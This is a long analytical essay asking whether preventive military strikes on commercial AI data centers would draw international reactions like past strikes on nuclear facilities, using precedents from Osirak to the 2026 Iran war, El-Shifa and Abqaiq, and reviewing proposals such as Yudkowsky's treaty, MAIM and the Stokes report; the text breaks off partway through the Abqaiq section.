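# Would strikes on commercial AI data centers be received like strikes on nuclear facilities?

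## How governments reacted to strikes on nuclear facilities

An AI data center is a building full of specialized chips on which companies train artificial intelligence models and run them for customers. Some strategists now ask whether a state might bomb one to hold back a rival's AI, much as Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981. Nobody can be sure how other governments would react. The closest precedents are strikes on nuclear facilities, notably in Iraq in 1981, Syria in 2007, Iran in June 2025, and Iran again in the war that began on 28 February 2026.

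Other states can keep quiet about a strike or respond with statements and votes, which do the striking state little harm. They can harm it more by imposing sanctions, cutting aid, withholding arms or using force. Their choice depends partly on law, so this section covers the legal rules first.

### The rules in the UN Charter

Article 2(4) of the 1945 United Nations Charter prohibits members from threatening or using force against the territorial integrity or political independence of any state, with two exceptions.

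One is self-defense. Article 51 preserves each state's right to defend itself, alone or with allies, "if an armed attack occurs against a Member of the United Nations". An armed attack here means a grave use of force, much more serious than a border skirmish. The right lasts until the Security Council has taken the measures needed to keep the peace, and a state that invokes the right must report to the Council immediately.

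The other exception is force that the Security Council authorizes. Article 42 lets the Council use air, sea or land forces if it judges that sanctions would not be enough. It could therefore lawfully approve bombing a weapons plant years before any weapon existed, but it approved none of the four strikes.

The wording of Article 51 of the UN Charter leaves open whether a state must be attacked before it can use force in self-defense. Some governments and lawyers read "if an armed attack occurs" literally. Others, some of whom rely on the drafting history of 1945, accept anticipatory self-defense, meaning force against an attack that has not begun but is said to be imminent. Their usual test dates back to 1837, when British forces crossed the Niagara River and burned the *Caroline*, an American steamer that was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, answered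 that Britain would have to show a need so pressing that it left no choice of means and no time to deliberate.

A preventive strike uses force against a capability that might become a threat later, when no attack is under way or imminent. Few governments accept that a state may do this on its own authority. In 2004 a panel convened by Secretary-General Kofi Annan accepted the use of force against an imminent attack, but advised that a state with good grounds for preventive force should present them to the Security Council.

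Strikes on nuclear facilities are hard to justify under the *Caroline* test, which permits anticipatory self-defense only when an attack is imminent. Before a half-built reactor could contribute to an attack, someone would have to finish it, make a bomb from its products and decide to use the bomb. States that bomb such facilities have therefore tended to argue that the last chance to stop the weapon is about to pass, applying the imminence requirement to the opportunity to act rather than to the attack.

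### Osirak, 1981

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor near Baghdad that belonged to the Iraqi state. French companies were building it, and Italian companies had supplied laboratories on the same site for handling radioactive material. The foreign suppliers had been attacked before, in April 1979, when saboteurs blew up reactor parts in a warehouse at La Seyne-sur-Mer, on the French coast, shortly before the parts were due to be shipped. Israel's government said it had struck before the reactor was fueled to spare Baghdad the fallout, and on a Sunday because it expected the foreign experts to be away. The strike killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French technician.

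Israel claimed the raid was self-defense. Twelve days later, all fifteen members of the Security Council, including the United States and France, rejected that claim by voting for *Resolution 487* (1981). The resolution quoted Article 2(4) of the UN Charter in full and strongly condemned the raid as a "clear violation" of the Charter.

Iraq's nonproliferation record helped its case at the UN Security Council. Iraq had joined the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. It had also accepted safeguards, the inspections and accounting that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nuclear material does not go to weapons. The Council noted that the IAEA had found these safeguards satisfactorily applied and that Israel had never joined the treaty. It called on Israel to open its own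 nuclear facilities to safeguards and said Iraq deserved redress.

The resolution imposed no sanctions. Jeane Kirkpatrick, the US ambassador, had worked out the wording with Iraq's foreign minister, and the United States would have vetoed any text with penalties. The General Assembly, in which every UN member has a vote, also condemned the strike in November.

The United States and the IAEA both penalized Israel for the raid. The United States held back four F-16 fighters due for delivery, and later other aircraft, while it considered whether Israel had broken the condition that it use US-made arms only for legitimate self-defense. It lifted the hold in August, about ten weeks after the raid. The IAEA's General Conference, the yearly meeting of all its members, cut off technical assistance to Israel in September 1981 and rejected the credentials of Israel's delegates a year later. The United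 States walked out in protest and suspended its participation in the agency for some months, so the rejection probably hurt the IAEA more than Israel.

France lost a citizen and a large contract in Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor. It voted to condemn the raid in the UN Security Council but did little else. Nine months after the raid, in March 1982, François Mitterrand became the first French president to make a state visit to Israel.

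### Al-Kibar, 2007

On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a large building at al-Kibar, near the Euphrates in eastern Syria. Syria complained to the UN that Israel had violated its airspace, but described the target as an unused military building, then cleared the site and built over it. In April 2008 the US government published photographs and an intelligence assessment that Syria had been secretly building a reactor there with North Korean help. Israel did not officially admit the raid until March 2018.

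North Korea was almost the only foreign government to condemn the raid. Syria's Arab neighbors said very little. No government brought the matter to a vote in the Security Council, and none is known to have penalized Israel.

Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, criticized Israel for bombing the site before inspectors could examine it and the United States for withholding its intelligence from them. The agency's formal proceedings, however, concerned Syria. In May 2011 the IAEA concluded that the bombed building was very likely a reactor that Syria should have declared. The next month its 35-country Board of Governors found Syria in breach of its safeguards agreement and referred it to the Security Council, which took no action.

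Other governments' silence is weak evidence that they accepted the strike. Israel had not claimed responsibility and Syria denied that it had lost anything important, so no other government had to take a side. If Syria had shown the world a ruined reactor, some of those governments would surely have spoken.

### Iran, June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement for failing to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day and continued until 24 June. The United States joined on 22 June, striking the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow and the nuclear site at Esfahan, according to Nuclear News' *IAEA provides updates on Iran nuclear facilities* (2026). The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) reports damage to seven declared facilities that had held nuclear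 material and to an unfinished reactor at Khondab. All of them belonged to the Iranian state. Iran's Bushehr power plant, which Russia built, was not damaged.

In a letter to the Security Council, the United States described its strikes as collective self-defense, meaning the defense of an ally, and said they were meant to destroy Iran's capacity to enrich uranium. Despite the self-defense label, that purpose fits a preventive strike.

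Most governments that commented either condemned the Israeli strikes or asked both sides to stop, while several of Israel's allies backed it or issued no statement. Reuters' *UN Security Council meets on Iran* (2025) reported that Russia, China and Pakistan had circulated a draft resolution that called for a ceasefire and condemned the attacks on nuclear sites. A resolution needs nine votes and no veto, and the United States, one of the striking states, was likely to oppose this one. A ceasefire began before the draft could be adopted. The United Nations' *Diplomacy, Dialogue, Verification Remain Best Option* records that the Council's 24 June meeting was about the 2015 agreement that had limited Iran's nuclear program.

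Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, reminded the Board of resolutions that the agency's General Conference adopted in 1985 and 1990, after Iraq bombed the unfinished Bushehr plant during its war with Iran. Under those resolutions, any armed attack on peaceful nuclear facilities violates the UN Charter. In a statement released on 23 June, he also told the Board that the conflict risked "collapsing the global nuclear non-proliferation regime" (IAEA, 2025). The National (2026) reported that Iran faulted the agency for failing to condemn the strikes and said an IAEA resolution had given Israel a green light.

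Governments' actions over the following months are more telling than their statements, because nearly all the material pressure fell on Iran, the state that had been bombed. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July. Britain, France and Germany then used a mechanism in the 2015 agreement to restore earlier UN sanctions on Iran. According to a British statement in a United Nations transcript, the process finished on 28 September 2025 and revived six Security Council resolutions. Russia and China disputed its validity. Britain cited Iran's failures under the agreement, most of which predate the bombing. The three governments might well have acted without the bombing, but it did not deter them.

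In November the IAEA Board passed a resolution pressing Iran again, by 19 votes to 3 with 12 abstentions. Iran responded by ending an agreement on renewed inspections that it had signed in Cairo in September. Its foreign minister complained that the resolution had "disrupted the process of interactions and cooperation" (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*).

### Iran, from February 2026

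The second war was much larger than the first, and nuclear sites were a small part of it. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reported that the opening American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and hit command posts, air defenses, missile sites and airfields. Both governments gave Iran's nuclear program as one of their reasons. Yet Arab News' *No sign Iran's nuclear sites were hit, IAEA says* (2026) reported that on 2 March Grossi told the Board he had no indication that any nuclear facility had been hit, moments before Iran's envoy said one had been hit the previous day.

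Satellite images showed the IAEA that the entrance buildings of the main enrichment plant at Natanz were damaged. A heavy water plant at Khondab, which Iran said was struck on 27 March, was badly damaged and stopped working. Iran reported a strike on its yellowcake plant at Ardakan the same day. According to Naharnet's *Iran calls on IAEA to condemn strikes on under-construction nuclear site* (2026), Iran asked the IAEA in July to condemn American strikes on Darkhovin, an unfinished power plant. *Iran demands 'zero-tolerance' on nuclear strikes* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster's Press TV, gave a total of 17 attacks on Iranian nuclear facilities by early June. Such totals depend on which sites are counted. The IAEA does not class the heavy water plant as a nuclear facility, because it holds no nuclear material.

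Bushehr was the most delicate site. Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, built its working reactor and supplies staff to run it, and two more Russian reactors are planned there. In March a strike destroyed a structure about 350 metres from the reactor. Nuclear News reports that another projectile landed close by on 4 April and a fragment killed a worker. Radiation levels did not rise. Many Russian staff reportedly left.

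Russia's stake in Bushehr has had some effect. Iran still admits inspectors to the plant at Russia's insistence, according to FDD (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that favors a hard line on Tehran. It is hard to say whether Russia's stake also restrained the attackers, because a hit on a running reactor could spread radioactive material across the Gulf, which is reason enough to avoid one whoever built it.

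On 11 March, the Security Council voted 13 to 0, with two abstentions, to condemn Iran for its attacks on neighboring states (Mishra, 2026, *Security Council adopts Gulf-backed resolution condemning Iran attacks; Russia bid fails*). The resolution was sponsored by 135 countries and did not mention the American and Israeli attacks (Middle East Eye, 2026, *UN Security Council condemns Iran attacks on Gulf*).

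A Russian draft resolution that called on all sides to de-escalate won four votes in the Security Council, with two against and nine abstentions. Dawn's *US vetoes Russian UNSC resolution on Iran war* (2026) called the American vote a veto, but the draft would have failed without it because it was five votes short of the nine it needed.

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2817* (2026) emphasized merchant shipping near the Strait of Hormuz, international trade, energy security and the world economy. Iran had struck countries that said they were not party to the war and had disrupted international commerce. One resolution is limited evidence, but the contrast with the muted response to Natanz suggests that governments react more sharply when a strike harms their own interests.

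The diplomacy since then has followed the pattern of 2025. In June, President Trump signed a deal at Versailles that set a 60-day deadline for ending the war and settling the nuclear question. That deadline was about to expire in August, according to WTOP News' *The 60-day deadline for an Iran peace deal is expiring* (2026). In September, the IAEA's Board referred Iran to the Security Council for shutting out inspectors. Iran told the agency in November that it could not discuss monitoring while the United States was threatening to bomb its nuclear facilities again, according to the Associated Press. Six days after that report, the United States joined Britain, France and Germany in accusing Iran of "stonewalling" over the sites that American and Israeli aircraft had bombed, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026).

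### Words and costs

The table compares the four cases. For Iran, most reactions concerned the wars as a whole, so nobody can say exactly how much of the anger was about the nuclear sites. UN News (2025) reported 606 people killed in Iran and 28 in Israel in the 2025 war, but gave no separate figure for nuclear facilities.

| | Osirak, 1981 | Al-Kibar, 2007 | Iran, June 2025 | Iran, from February 2026 |
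|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striking state | Israel | Israel | Israel, United States | Israel, United States |
| Owner | Iraqi state | Syrian state | Iranian state | Iranian state |
| Foreign builders or staff | French builders, Italian laboratory suppliers | North Korean help, by the US account | None running the bombed plants | Russian builders and staff at Bushehr |
| Safeguards status | In place, IAEA satisfied | Secret reactor; breach found in 2011 | In place; breach found the day before | Inspectors shut out of the sites bombed in 2025 |
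| Deaths at the sites | Ten Iraqi soldiers, one French technician | No confirmed toll | No separate toll | One worker at Bushehr; no toll for other sites |
| Who condemned | Security Council (15 to 0), General Assembly, IAEA | Syria, North Korea | Iran, Russia, China, Pakistan and many others | Iran, Russia and others; more governments opposed the war than backed it |
| Who stayed silent | No Council member | Almost everyone | Some of Israel's allies | Most governments took no clear side |
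| What the striking state paid | Ten-week hold on US aircraft; loss of IAEA assistance | Nothing known | Iranian missiles; no UN penalty | Iranian missiles and drones, a closed Strait of Hormuz, damage to reputation; no UN penalty |

Governments commonly condemned the strikes, and the one on al-Kibar is the only real exception. Penalties from third parties were rare and mild. The most serious consequences came from the state under attack. Iran's missiles killed people in Israel in 2025, and in 2026 Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz and fired on American bases and Arab countries. Iraq was at war with Iran in 1981 and could not retaliate in a similar way, and Syria chose not to. The target's arsenal is therefore a better guide than UN votes to the likely consequences of a strike.

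Polls in 30 countries also found average opposition of 81 percent to the 2026 war, and the reputations of the United States and Israel fell. It is too early to know whether this will have measurable consequences for either country.

This evidence is seriously limited because Israel took part in all four strikes, and its closest ally, the United States, can veto any Security Council sanctions. The cases therefore show how governments treat Israel and the United States at least as much as how they treat strikes on nuclear facilities. China or Russia could also veto sanctions after a strike of its own, but Western governments could impose separate sanctions, as they did on Russia over Ukraine. A country without a veto or a powerful ally might face a much harsher response than Israel did.

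### How a commercial AI data center differs

Every facility in the table belonged to the government that the striking state feared, but most large AI data centers belong to companies. A state that bombed one would destroy private property and would have to explain why a company's building counts as a threat from the host government.

A data center may also serve a hospital, a bank, a software firm and an army in the same hour, sometimes on the same chips, whereas an enrichment plant makes only reactor fuel or bomb material. If an attacker claimed that the data center was a military target, critics would immediately list people who used it for something else.

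French and Italian firms had contracts at Osirak, and Russia has a reactor at Bushehr, but few other countries stood to lose much money from the destruction of either. A commercial data center may have an owner in one country, lenders in a second and customers in dozens more. Those customers would notice the outage within seconds, so the silence that followed al-Kibar would not be possible. The Council's attention to shipping and trade in March 2026 is some reason to expect louder protests from governments whose own firms were hurt. However, France did not punish Israel after Osirak, despite the death of a French citizen and the loss of a contract, which is a reason for doubt.

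When Israel struck Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025, it could cite the IAEA's finding a day earlier that Iran was not complying with its safeguards obligations. No treaty prohibits a state or company from building a powerful AI model, and no inspectorate checks what data centers do, so a state that bombed an AI data center could cite only its own intelligence.

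## What a preventive strike on an AI data center is, and who has proposed one

A preventive strike on an AI data center is a physical attack by one state to destroy or disable a data center in another. The two states are at peace, and the attacker acts because it fears what the AI trained there could do later. No state has yet carried out such a strike. A few writers have proposed strikes or the threat of them, but they disagree about who should strike whom and why.

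Most of the proposals also include hacking, which governments have tended to treat more leniently than bombing. The computer worm Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, wrecked about a thousand centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, yet Iran did not claim to have suffered an armed attack.

### Cloud sites, training sites and sites that do both

A cloud data center rents storage and computing power to many customers. Destroying one would hurt those customers immediately and would probably do little to delay a new AI model.

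AI training needs different equipment, which Vogt and Kollars (2026) describe in *Data Center Warfare* as densely packed clusters of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work. A training cluster can hold more than 100,000 GPUs, and a single training run may soon need a gigawatt of power, enough for a city. The chips can work on one model for weeks or months, while few outsiders depend on them. The argument for a preventive strike therefore applies best to training sites.

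Many data centers both train AI models and run finished ones to answer users' queries, possibly on the same chips. Running a model takes about half as much power as training it. Companies are also refitting older data centers with a mix of GPUs and ordinary processors. A building could train a model in spring and serve hospitals in autumn, and look the same in satellite images. The striking state would need intelligence from inside the company to tell which it was doing, and the host state could plausibly reply that the site was serving customers.

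Timing also makes a strike harder to justify. A finished model is a file that its owner can copy to other sites, so bombing the building where it was trained may not eliminate it. A strike meant to stop a model from being created has to come before training ends, when the model has not yet harmed anyone.

### Prevention, war and punishment

A state might also bomb a data center during a war because the enemy's armed forces rely on it. The two sides are already fighting, so the legal question is whether the building is a military objective, meaning that it contributes effectively to military action and that destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. Cloud sites can meet this test, since armies store and process data in them. According to Fortune (2026), David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, argued in an article that data infrastructure will connect the Pentagon's missiles,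 aircraft, satellites and drones. An enemy's lawyers could quote that argument to defend an attack on an American company.

Other attacks are meant to punish a government or make it change its behavior, so the attacker chooses a target for its value to the owner and may not care what the machines compute. *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn't Ready* (Balents, 2026) describes Iran's March 2026 drone attacks on Amazon data centers in the Gulf as retaliation for the American and Israeli campaign. Armed reprisals are unlawful in peacetime, and the UN General Assembly declared in 1970 that states must refrain from them.

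An attack can be preventive and also part of an existing war. In 1943 Norwegian commandos, and later American bombers, attacked the Vemork plant in occupied Norway because Germany was taking its heavy water for nuclear research. The plant belonged to Norsk Hydro, a private company whose main business was fertilizer. The Allies did not have to justify using force against Germany because they were already at war with it. Even so, Norway's government in exile, itself an ally, protested after the November bombing killed more than twenty civilians. A state that wanted to hold back a rival's AI would likewise find a strike easier to justify during a war that had begun over something else.

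### Yudkowsky's treaty, 2023

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, believes that superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. In an essay for *Time* in March 2023, he called for a worldwide ban on large training runs, with governments tracking GPUs and capping the computing power that anyone may use. If a country outside the agreement built a GPU cluster, he wrote, member countries should fear a war between nations less than a breach of the ban and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

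The striking states would be members of the agreement, and the target could be any country that defied it. They would justify the strike by citing a danger to all of humanity, including the people of the host state. Yudkowsky assumed that the major powers would already have agreed on the ban, so many of the governments judging the strike would have endorsed its purpose in advance. Israel had no comparable support in 1981. No such treaty exists, however, and a treaty does not normally bind a state that never joined it.

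### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, 2025

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) published *Superintelligence Strategy*. The paper is about superintelligence, AI that outperforms people in every strategically important field. They argued that a state that built it alone could threaten the survival of its rivals, and that a state that lost control of it could endanger everyone. In either case, according to *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, which summarizes the strategy, states "may preventively sabotage competing AI projects".

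Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang called this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return. Under MAIM, a state considering a race for superintelligence expects its rivals to notice and wreck the project, so it does not start. If the threat works, nobody has to carry it out. Another version of the text accordingly describes states threatening sabotage as a deterrent.

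The possible measures range from secretly degrading a training run to physically damaging the infrastructure. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes the most severe as strikes on computing sites and the energy infrastructure that supplies them. Power stations also supply homes, so attacking them could harm many people who have no connection to the AI company.

Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), any great power could be the attacker or the target. Since American companies were ahead in AI in 2025, the most obvious targets were in the United States. The attacker would justify a strike as necessary for its own survival, which resembles a claim of self-defense, but the capability it fears does not yet exist.

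Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say little about third states. Their argument concerns the state that races ahead and the rivals that want to stop it. To keep the standoff stable, they suggest that governments tell each other in advance how they would escalate, give rivals some view into their data centers, and build the centers far from cities. A remote location would protect neighbors, but customers abroad would still lose their service.

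Critics mostly questioned whether the threat would work. The same month, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research institute, objected to the nuclear comparison because nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack, whereas MAIM threatens states that have attacked nobody. They argued that MAIM could therefore push governments to strike early, or to hide and harden their AI projects.

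Peter Wildeford, a forecaster and AI policy researcher, said that threats to sabotage a rival's AI project involve uncertainty. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but progress in AI is gradual and partly hidden. Nobody can be sure that sabotage would do more than delay a project. The target might doubt that the threat was serious, and the state making it might not know when to act.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute accepted the idea of deterrence but wanted a different trigger. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang had focused on the point at which AI systems begin to improve AI with little human help. David Abecassis of the institute argued that this point would be hard for outsiders to see and might come too late for anyone to intervene safely. He wanted earlier limits that rivals could observe.

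Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja replied in September 2025 that MAIM does not depend on a close match with nuclear deterrence, and that threats have deterred states before without perfectly clear limits. They also said that large AI projects are hard to conceal from a capable intelligence service. That is a reasonable answer to the worry about detection. It is less helpful on reactions to a strike, because a government could be certain about a rival's training run and still have no evidence it could show to the Security Council.

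### The Stokes report, 2026

The most specific proposal came from Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration who works at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. His CNAS report *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs as well as people on a wide variety of tasks, is imminent or already exists. Stokes does not predict when AGI will arrive, and he doubts that it is yet the main goal of China's AI community.

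The executive summary recommends that officials use a simulated crisis to work out when and how Washington might act against a Chinese AGI project. It also advises preparing to copy the technology, by theft if necessary, in case China succeeds first. It does not mention bombing, but headlines such as The Star's *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026) were blunter.

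Stokes wrote that data centers "can be bombed with conventional munitions" (Wilkins 2026, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*). The options Stokes discussed included preventive strikes before China had AGI. At an online event on 3 September, Stokes said the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence would justify such action. Stokes also called strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war, according to the French technology site Developpez.com, and suggested that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation.

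In this proposal, the United States would strike China on the grounds that China was about to reach AGI first or had just done so. Stokes is most concerned about China's reaction, including the risk of a general war. The summary's recommendations treat allies as partners for diplomacy and don't cover how they would respond if American bombs destroyed a data center their own companies used.

Stokes's reasoning also applies to a Chinese strike on an American data center. Stokes considers how a "laggard state" might sabotage the leader's systems. That description now fits China better than the United States, which leads by some months according to an estimate Stokes cited from the research group Epoch AI. If Washington accepted that the state in second place is allowed to bomb the leader's data centers, it would have trouble condemning such a strike.

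CNAS presented the report rather differently than the headlines did. Its newsletter *Sharper* (2026), published ahead of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, described the report as a study of how the competition might unfold. The same issue included a piece by Stokes and a colleague urging President Trump to discuss military AI with Xi.

William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, said that striking data centers over how China might someday use them would be "the height of recklessness". This is the usual objection to preventive force and does not depend on any view about AI.

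The Chinese news site Guancha, in *"Extremely reckless"* (2026), accused Stokes of turning a hypothetical technology into a reason to attack civilian infrastructure. The full article, which Huaqiao Wang (2026) also carried, acknowledged that a think tank's report is not a US government decision and added that competition over technology does not justify war. After a real strike, China's government would probably also call its data centers civilian infrastructure, and other governments could easily do the same.

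Hu Xijin, the former editor of a Chinese state newspaper, warned that China would answer an attack on its data centers with missiles against the American mainland, according to the Taiwanese outlet SETN (2026). Hu does not speak for the government, but China has the weapons to carry out such a strike.

### Which beliefs raise the pressure to strike

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND examined when leaders might want to strike. They developed a set of variables that affect the risk of preventive war and applied them to three scenarios. They drew on older research into why states fight over shifts in power, which argues that a state that expects a rival to become much stronger may prefer to fight now because the rival cannot credibly promise to use its future strength with restraint.

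The pressure therefore depends heavily on what leaders believe about AI. It is greatest if they expect AGI to quickly bring decisive military and economic advantages and to give the first state to develop it a lead that others cannot close. Issue 430 of the newsletter Import AI noted that advisers who convince leaders that powerful AI will change the world may also make them more willing to attack.

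Leaders who expect AGI to spread slowly through the economy, or who think they could soon catch up, have less reason to risk a war. Stokes argues that AGI would not automatically give a state dominance, because the state would still have to use it effectively. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that AGI might not bring military dominance either, because cyberattacks have never disabled a whole society, even in Ukraine, where Russia had every incentive to try, and because AGI would have no reliable way into computers disconnected from outside networks.

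Uncertainty may make preventive action more tempting to leaders, or it may discourage them from taking great risks over a danger they cannot measure, according to a RAND paper on the AGI race (published in Spanish as *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*).

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the American AI industry more resilient, so that rivals would gain less from attacking it. Mueller was one of the RAND critics of MAIM.

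Burdette and Demelash concluded that war is unlikely in absolute terms, but that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. Stokes and the MAIM strategy mainly address the second, less likely case.

A strike to preserve a monopoly would also be harder to defend in public, because the striking state would already have the technology it called too dangerous for others. Israel faced a similar problem after its strike on Osirak, when the Security Council called on it to open its own nuclear facilities to inspectors.

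## Reactions to earlier attacks on commercial sites: El-Shifa, Abqaiq and Nord Stream

A commercial data center has many customers, so attacks on ordinary businesses may be a better guide than strikes on reactors to how governments would react to an attack on one. In 1998 the United States destroyed the El-Shifa medicine factory in Sudan. In 2019 drones and missiles hit Saudi Arabia's main oil-processing plant, at Abqaiq, and in 2022 saboteurs blew up the Nord Stream gas pipelines under the Baltic Sea.

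### El-Shifa, 1998

On 20 August 1998 American cruise missiles destroyed the El-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum North, Sudan, and killed a night watchman. Other American missiles hit al-Qaeda camps in Afghanistan the same day. Thirteen days earlier al-Qaeda had bombed the US embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, killing 224 people. The United States told the Security Council that both strikes were self-defense under Article 51 of the UN Charter.

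The United States included the factory partly as a preventive measure. US officials said it was helping to make chemical weapons that al-Qaeda's leader, Osama bin Laden, might obtain. Their main evidence was a soil sample that an agent had collected near the site. The CIA said the sample contained EMPTA, an ingredient of the nerve agent VX.

El-Shifa was also a working business. Salah Idris, a Sudanese-born businessman living in Saudi Arabia, had bought it five months before the strike. It made a large share of Sudan's human and veterinary medicines, and a UN committee had approved its contract to sell a veterinary drug to Iraq. On the day of the strike, an American intelligence official told reporters that the government knew of no commercial products made there. Officials soon had to retract this and conceded that they had not known who owned the plant.

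Idris hired Thomas Tullius, a chemist at Boston University, who found no EMPTA in samples from the ruins. Those samples came from different spots than the CIA's and Idris paid for the tests, so they do not prove the CIA wrong. But the CIA never published its own results, and in 2004 the 9/11 Commission reported that no independent evidence had emerged to support the agency's assessment.

Sudan asked the Security Council to send a mission to inspect the site. Arab and African governments supported the request, as did former US president Jimmy Carter. The United States saw no need for an inquiry, and the Council never voted on one. Britain, Germany and Israel backed the American strikes, while Russia condemned them. As with Iran, it is hard to separate opinions about one target from opinions about the whole operation, which also hit al-Qaeda's camps, and few governments objected to that part.

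After the United States struck El-Shifa, Sudan led journalists through the rubble and asked for inspectors, which Syria did not do after the attack on al-Kibar. Sudan got more sympathy than Syria, but no government is known to have penalized the United States.

The owner had little more success. The US Treasury froze Idris's American bank accounts but released them in 1999 after he sued. He also sought about $50 million for the factory. A federal appeals court rejected that claim in 2004, ruling that the government's constitutional duty to pay for property it takes does not cover a target the president has designated as enemy property. In a second case, the full appeals court in Washington ruled in 2010 that judges could not review the president's reasons for the strike, because the Constitution leaves such decisions to the elected branches. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case the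 next year. No court ever decided whether the factory had anything to do with chemical weapons. The rulings also leave open whether an owner would have a better claim under international law.

The economic harm from the El-Shifa strike fell mostly on Sudan, which was poor and had few other sources of medicine. Werner Daum, Germany's ambassador there at the time, later guessed that several tens of thousands of people had died as a result, though nobody has measured the death toll. Foreign governments and companies lost almost nothing, which probably helps explain why so few of them pressed for an inquiry.

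A state that bombed an AI data center might have even less evidence to show than the United States had for its 1998 strike on El-Shifa. An outside laboratory can test soil for traces of a nerve agent's ingredients, but an unfinished AI model leaves no such traces, and the bombing might destroy the machines that held it.

### Abqaiq, 2019

Before dawn on 14 September 2019, drones and cruise missiles struck the Khurais oil field and the Abqaiq processing plant, both owned by Saudi Arabia's national oil company, Saudi Aramco. Abqaiq removes hydrogen sulfide from crude oil and makes the oil stable enough to ship. It could process seven million barrels a day, more than any other plant of its kind. The Congressional Research Service's *Attacks on Saudi Oil Facilities*, citing Bloomberg, lists 16 hits there, five of them on the towers that stabilize the oil. Nobody is known to have died.

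After the Abqaiq attack, Saudi Arabia lost about 5.7 million barrels a day of production, more than half its output and about 6 percent of the world's supply. On the next trading day, oil prices had their largest one-day rise in a decade. Brent crude, the international benchmark, rose more than $7 to $68.42 a barrel, according to *Statement of Linda Capuano* (2019), the Senate testimony of the US government's chief energy statistician.

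The shock soon passed. CSIS, a Washington think tank, noted at the time that Aramco sold oil from storage and cut its own refining to leave more crude for foreign customers. Exports returned to normal within days, according to industry sources that Capuano cited, and by 30 September prices were lower than before the attack. NS Energy reported that on 3 October the Saudi energy minister put production at 9.9 million barrels a day, slightly above the earlier average.

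#### Who did it

The Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement that controls much of northern Yemen, claimed responsibility for the Abqaiq attack. They had been fighting a Saudi-led coalition since 2015. Iran denied involvement and repeated the denial in a note that Swiss diplomats passed to Washington.

On 18 September the Saudi military displayed wreckage from what it said were 18 drones and seven cruise missiles. Its spokesman, Colonel Turki al-Maliki, said the missiles' 700-kilometre range was too short for a launch from Yemen and that the weapons had come from the north. He called the attack "unquestionably sponsored by Iran". The Iran Primer (2019) notes that he did not say Iran had launched it, and that he said investigators were still looking for the launch site. But a senior Trump administration official said the weapons had come from Iranian territory, according to Al Arabiya's *Al-Maliki*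 (2019).

France initially doubted the Houthi claim but sent its own experts to investigate, according to Courthouse News. On 23 September, nine days after the attack, the leaders of France, Germany and the United Kingdom (the "E3") blamed Iran in a *Joint statement by the heads of state and government* (2019). They wrote that there was "no other plausible explanation" but supported further investigation.

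The UN took longer to establish where the weapons came from. In December 2019 the secretary-general told the Security Council that his staff could not yet confirm their origin. In January 2020 the UN's experts on Yemen concluded that the Houthis were unlikely to have carried out the attack, since the weapons could not have reached the sites from Houthi territory. According to the Iran Primer's *U.N. Report*, the experts did not blame Iran. By June 2020 the secretary-general's staff could confirm the source, and the United Nations' *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2020) describes the missiles and drones they examined as Iranian in origin. One ignition coil from the debris had gone to Iran in 2016, and parts of the missiles' fuel system in March 2018.

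The weapons' Iranian origin does not prove that Iran fired them, since Iran also armed the Houthis, but their origin and range together make Iranian responsibility very likely. Iran's foreign minister, Javad Zarif, accused Washington of coercing the UN into using forged documents, according to Crisis Group, a research organization that works on preventing wars. By the time the UN reached a conclusion, oil prices had long since recovered and there was little pressure to act on it.

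#### Whose country was attacked

On 16 September President Trump told a reporter that he had not promised to protect Saudi Arabia and that the attack "wasn't an attack on us", according to the White House transcript. Two days later Secretary of State Mike Pompeo called it an act of war against the Saudis "directly", because it had happened on their soil (Reuters' *Pompeo says attack was 'act of war' on Saudi Arabia, seeks coalition* (2019)).

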